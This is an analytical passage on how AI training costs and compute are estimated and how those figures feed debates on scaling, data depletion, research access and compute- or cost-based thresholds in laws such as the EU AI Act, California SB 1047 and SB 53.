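The reported cost for BLOOM is itself an estimate. The project had a budget of about €3 million, and Cottier and colleagues assigned 37 percent of it to the final training run, matching the run's share of the energy used. The figure for OPT-175B comes from Meta's training log, which records 793.5 hours at $2,500 per hour. That rate looks more like rent than depreciation, which may be why the rental estimate came closer to the reported cost.

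The amortized estimate is too low for both models, while the rental estimate is too high for BLOOM and too low for OPT-175B. All four estimates are within a factor of three of the reported costs. Because the developers of both models had disclosed the computing resources they used, the comparison mostly tests the prices. It does not show how well Epoch AI can estimate the cost of a model like GPT-4, whose chip-hours it has to infer.

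Estimates can also change from one edition of the Index to the next. The 2024 edition put the cost of training the original Transformer at $930, and the 2025 edition put it at $670, 28 percent less. The estimates for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra rose slightly. A new base year for inflation can't explain these changes, because it would have moved all the figures in the same proportion.

A revised rental price is a more likely explanation. The estimate for Llama 2-70B also fell, from $3.9 million to about $3 million, although Meta had published that model's chip-hours before either edition came out. The implied price of an A100-hour dropped from $2.29 to roughly $1.74, close to the $1.71 implied by Cottier and colleagues' rental estimate for BLOOM, which was also trained on A100s.

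## How the figures are used in debates on scaling and regulation

### The growth of training costs

Many arguments about AI depend more on how fast training costs rise than on the cost of any single model, an estimate of which can easily be wrong by a factor of three. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the amortized cost of training frontier models has grown 2.4-fold per year since 2016, with a 90 percent interval of 2.0 to 2.9. They count a model as frontier if it was among the ten with the most training compute when it came out, giving 41 models up to the end of 2023. Cloud-rental costs grew at a similar rate, 2.5-fold per year (2.1 to 3.1).

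The two growth rates are close even though rental costs are about twice as high on average. The researchers fit a straight line to the logarithm of cost over time, and the slope of that line is the growth rate. Doubling every cost moves the line up without changing its slope. Errors that vary at random from model to model also partly cancel out. Cottier and colleagues therefore trust the rental method for growth rates but not for the cost of a particular model whose developer owns its chips.

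Errors that change over time affect the estimated growth rate. Excluding the models trained on Google's chips, whose prices the researchers had to guess, raises it to about threefold per year. Over five years, costs would grow about 80-fold at the lower rate and 240-fold at the higher one.

Epoch AI now estimates that training costs grow 3.5-fold per year, but gives no uncertainty interval. That fits its other current figures. If training compute grows fivefold per year and a dollar buys 49 percent more chip performance each year, costs should grow about 3.4-fold. The 2.4-fold rate covers all kinds of frontier models since 2016, while the fivefold growth in compute is for language models since 2020, so the higher cost figure doesn't necessarily mean costs are growing faster than before.

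### The billion-dollar projection

In 2024, Cottier and colleagues projected that the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion to train by the start of 2027. They started from GPT-4, released in March 2023 at an amortized cost of $40 million, and extended the trend by 3.8 years:

$40 million × 2.4^3.8 ≈ $1.1 billion

The interval for the growth rate alone gives a range of about $560 million to $2.3 billion, before any error in the GPT-4 estimate.

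In 2025, the projected growth of 2.4-fold per year looked low. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which Elon Musk's xAI released that July, cost $490 million to train, compared with about $305 million on the trend line for that month. But Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which tracks the highest training cost in Epoch AI's database up to July 2026, finds that this cost has grown roughly tenfold since GPT-4, less than the 18-fold growth the projection implied. No run on the chart had reached $1 billion.

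So the projection will probably fail if it is judged by published amortized estimates. Those estimates can't settle whether anyone has spent $1 billion on a run, because Epoch AI has them for only some models and the leading developers disclose little. Those developers could easily afford such a run. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. That money also pays for experiments and for serving customers.

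The outcome also depends on the price of a chip-hour. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours and assumes a rental price of about $2 per hour, for a total of about $490 million. A second calculation, based on depreciation and electricity, gives the same total. At the $5.51 per hour implied by the AI Index's figure for Llama 3.1-405B, training Grok 4 would have cost $1.36 billion, and the projection would have come true a year and a half early. The number of chip-hours is also uncertain because the estimate relies on xAI's public statements, which are often vague.

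Stanford HAI reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in July 2024 that training runs costing around $1 billion were already underway. No model released over the following year has a published cost estimate that high. Amodei may have been including costs beyond the final training run, or referring to a model that Anthropic or a competitor never released.

### Running out of text

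Training data, like money, may limit scaling. Stanford HAI's 2025 AI Index cites Epoch AI's forecast, made with 80 percent confidence, that developers will have fully used the stock of public text sometime between 2026 and 2032. The indexed web holds an estimated 510 trillion tokens, and Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that developers often train on, holds about 130 trillion.

A rough calculation gives a date inside that window. Alibaba's Qwen3 models, released in April 2025, were trained on 36 trillion tokens. If the largest datasets keep growing 3.7-fold per year, they will reach 510 trillion tokens in about spring 2027. At the 2025 Index's rate of 2.8-fold per year, they will reach that size in late 2027. Epoch AI's forecast is more careful, because it accounts for the quality of the text and for training on it more than once.

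Forecasts depend heavily on such assumptions. Epoch AI had predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2024, but it moved the date after new research found that carefully filtered web pages work better than curated collections and that models can train on the same text several times. Many developers also use up the stock sooner by training a small model on far more text than would be the most efficient use of compute, because a small model is cheaper to run afterward.

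Developers could still make progress after using the whole stock of human text, but they would have to find other ways to improve their models. Stanford HAI found no definitive evidence in 2026 that AI-generated text can fully replace human text in pre-training. Mixing the two can speed up training five- to tenfold at scale, though the final model is no better than one trained on human text alone. Better data selection looks more promising. Olmo 3.1 Think, an open model with 32 billion parameters, matches Grok 4 on several benchmarks with about a ninetieth of the parameters.

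### Who can afford to train models

Cottier and colleagues conclude that if costs keep rising, only the best-funded organizations will be able to train frontier models. In the 2025 Index, Stanford HAI wrote that academia already lacks the data, computing power and money to train them. The acquisition cost, about $800 million for GPT-4, supports this argument best.

For 2025, Stanford HAI lists 95 notable models, 87 of them from industry and one from academia. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba together produced 42. These counts seem to confirm the concentration, but they are weak evidence that cost keeps universities out, because cost is one of the criteria for including a model.

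Researchers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, dispute the idea that useful AI has to be expensive. In *AI's Never Just One Thing*, they collect training costs for models of many kinds:

| Model | Estimated compute cost of training |
|---|---|
| SmolLM2, a small language model | $250,000 |
| Granite 3.0-8B, from IBM | $1.7 million |
| OLMo 3.1, a mid-sized open model | $2.75 million |
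| Qwen3-32B, from Alibaba | $16 million |
| Kimi K2.5, a large open model | Up to $35 million |

According to the same researchers, many older models still widely used, such as OpenAI's speech recognizer Whisper, would cost at most a few thousand dollars to train today. They also describe VibeThinker, a small coding model whose developer, Weibo, spent $7,800 on the final stage of training.

VibeThinker also shows the limits of their case, because it is a modified version of an Alibaba model whose earlier stages cost an estimated $435,000. Cheap specialized models depend on someone paying for the general ones and releasing them. Hugging Face also has a commercial interest in open models, and some of its figures, including the one for Kimi K2.5, are extrapolated from other developers' costs. Still, even the most expensive model in the table cost less than a tenth as much as Grok 4.

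Both sides can be right because they are addressing different questions. Rising costs keep universities from competing to build the largest models, but not from training models that people find useful, and a consortium or a well-funded nonprofit could afford the few million dollars this takes. How much it matters that universities can't compete at the frontier depends on how far open models stay behind it, which cost estimates don't measure.

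### Thresholds in law

Legislators have used both compute and cost to decide which models a law should cover.

| Law | Threshold | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP | Duties began to apply in August 2025 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10^26 operations | President Biden issued it in October 2023; President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| California SB 1047 | More than 10^26 operations and a cost above $100 million | Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
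| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations, with the heaviest duties for developers whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million | Took effect in January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | As first passed: more than 10^26 operations and a cost above $100 million | Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025, with agreed changes that follow SB 53 and a start date of January 1, 2027 |

The EU presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", and its developer must assess and reduce systemic risks. The developer can argue that the model doesn't belong in that class, and the European Commission can also put models below the threshold in it.

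Epoch AI estimates that no model released before President Trump revoked the executive order was trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. It estimates that Grok 3, released a month later, used 4.6 × 10^26. The order's reporting requirements could still have applied to xAI while it was training the model.

#### Errors near the EU threshold

In mid-2025, Epoch AI listed 33 models that it believed were above 10^25 FLOP, and 22 more that were probably below that threshold but that it couldn't rule out. It had numerical estimates for 25 of the 33. Fourteen of those estimates are at or below 3 × 10^25 FLOP, so if they were three times too high, the true values would be at or below the threshold.

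Epoch AI also tested its benchmark method on models whose training compute it knew. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90 percent interval of 1.1 to 5.0. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B used 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU threshold, but the method's estimate from its benchmark scores was 1.5 × 10^25, which would have wrongly placed it above the threshold.

A developer can estimate training compute much better than an outsider can, because it knows how many chips it used and for how long. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, developers can count operations from the model's architecture or calculate compute from hardware use, and the estimate should be accurate to within 30 percent. That margin seems realistic, since the two methods differ by only 9 percent for Llama 2-70B.

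The guidelines also require developers to count later training and the compute used to generate synthetic training data, in addition to pre-training. A model could therefore exceed the legal threshold of 10^25 FLOP even if Epoch AI correctly estimates its pre-training compute at just under that figure. Epoch AI's list is useful for seeing roughly how many models the law covers, but not for determining whether it covers a particular model near the threshold.

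#### GPT-4 and the $100 million line

A cost threshold has an additional problem, since legislators have to say which cost they mean. GPT-4 falls on either side of $100 million depending on the definition:

| What the figure covers | Estimate for GPT-4 | Above $100 million? |
|---|---|---|
| Final run, amortized cost | $40 million | No |
| Final run, cloud-rental cost | $79 million | No |
| All computing during development, amortized | $90 million | No |
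| All development, including staff | $140–190 million | Yes |
| Acquisition of the cluster | $800 million | Yes |

SB 1047 specified the average market price of cloud computing at the start of training, so the rental figure is the closest match. The result still depends on which cloud price is used. Epoch AI normally uses the discounted rate for customers who commit to three years, and a price 27 percent higher would have put GPT-4 above the bill's cost threshold. The bill would not have covered GPT-4 in any case, because the model's training compute was about a fifth of the bill's 10^26 FLOP threshold.

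For new models, the $100 million cost test in SB 1047 would have made little difference at first. At the speed Meta's chips achieved for Llama 3.1-405B, a training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 82 million H100-hours, which cost $163 million at $2 per hour. If chip performance per dollar keeps improving by 49 percent per year, as Epoch AI estimates it has since 2023, the cost of such a run falls below $100 million after about 15 months. The cost test would then have exempted models that the compute test alone would cover. SB 53 has no such exemption, so it will cover more models as computing gets cheaper, although its revenue test exempts small developers from the heaviest duties.

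### The case for and against compute thresholds

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argue that regulators should use compute as a first filter to pick out the models that deserve a closer look, and then test what those models can do. They favor compute because it tends to rise with a model's capabilities, developers can estimate it before training starts, and it is hard to reduce without making the model worse. They don't think it should determine which safety measures a developer has to take.

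Sara Hooker argues in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the link between compute and risk is too loose and changes too quickly for regulation to rely on compute thresholds. Better data and algorithms let small models overtake larger ones, and a model can also become more capable by using more compute when it answers a question. Governor Newsom made a related argument when he vetoed SB 1047, warning that smaller, specialized models could be as dangerous as the ones the bill covered.

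Later evidence supports part of Hooker's argument. Grok 4 had more pre-training data than any earlier model, but Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. This is a serious problem for a law that uses compute to measure danger, but less so for one that uses it as a filter. A filter only has to avoid missing too many dangerous models, and the Commission's power to designate models below 10^25 FLOP is meant to cover those it misses.

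A fixed compute threshold can also cover too many models. Epoch AI found that developers announced about two models per month above 10^25 FLOP during 2024. It projects about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, though this forecast depends on assumptions about investment and about how many developers train models close to the size of the largest one. Whether that is too many depends on the purpose of the law. If a model trained with 10^26 FLOP is dangerous in itself, the law should cover all of them, but if legislators want to watch only the most advanced models, they will have to keep raising the threshold.

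Some more recent proposals cover more than the final training run. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, point out that companies use most of their research compute on experiments, synthetic data and models they never release. A threshold for the final run excludes the experiments, some of which may make the next model more capable. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan had already argued in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that rules should apply to companies, based, for example, on their AI research spending, rather than to individual models.

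*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts wrote at Governor Newsom's request after the veto, was more favorable to compute. It considered training compute the most attractive threshold of its type but recommended combining it with other measures. SB 53 partly does this by adding a revenue test. Outsiders can check revenue much more easily than compute, at least for companies that publish accounts, but revenue is a poor guide to what a company's models can do.

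### Caveats in reports that cite the figures

Organizations sometimes drop qualifications when they repeat an estimate, even one of their own. The main text of the cost paper by Cottier and colleagues projects that the most expensive "publicly announced" model will cost about $1 billion. The abstract says that the largest training runs will cost more than $1 billion, without that restriction. The difference matters now that the most expensive runs may be unannounced. Epoch AI's database page also once said that costs were doubling every eight months, but the text below gave a growth rate of 2.4-fold per year, which means they double every nine and a half months.

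The 2026 AI Index gives less detail than the 2025 edition about Epoch AI's forecast of when public text will run out. In 2025, Stanford HAI gave the 80 percent interval and explained how overtraining and repeated data affect the date. In 2026, Stanford HAI kept the years and wrote that depletion "could" fall within them "under certain assumptions", but left out the probability. Readers of the newer edition can tell that the forecast is uncertain, but not that Epoch AI saw a one-in-five chance of a date outside the range.

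The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which Yoshua Bengio chaired for a group of governments, handles its main compute projection reasonably well. It projects that, if recent trends continue, some models will have used about 100 times the training compute of the largest 2023 models by the end of 2026. The report's rate of fourfold growth per year gives about that result over three and a half years. The projection was on course in July 2025, when Grok 4, at Epoch AI's estimate of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, had used ten times as much compute as Gemini 1.0 Ultra, the largest model of 2023. Both compute estimates are rough, and Epoch AI rates the one for Gemini 1.0 Ultra as low-precision.
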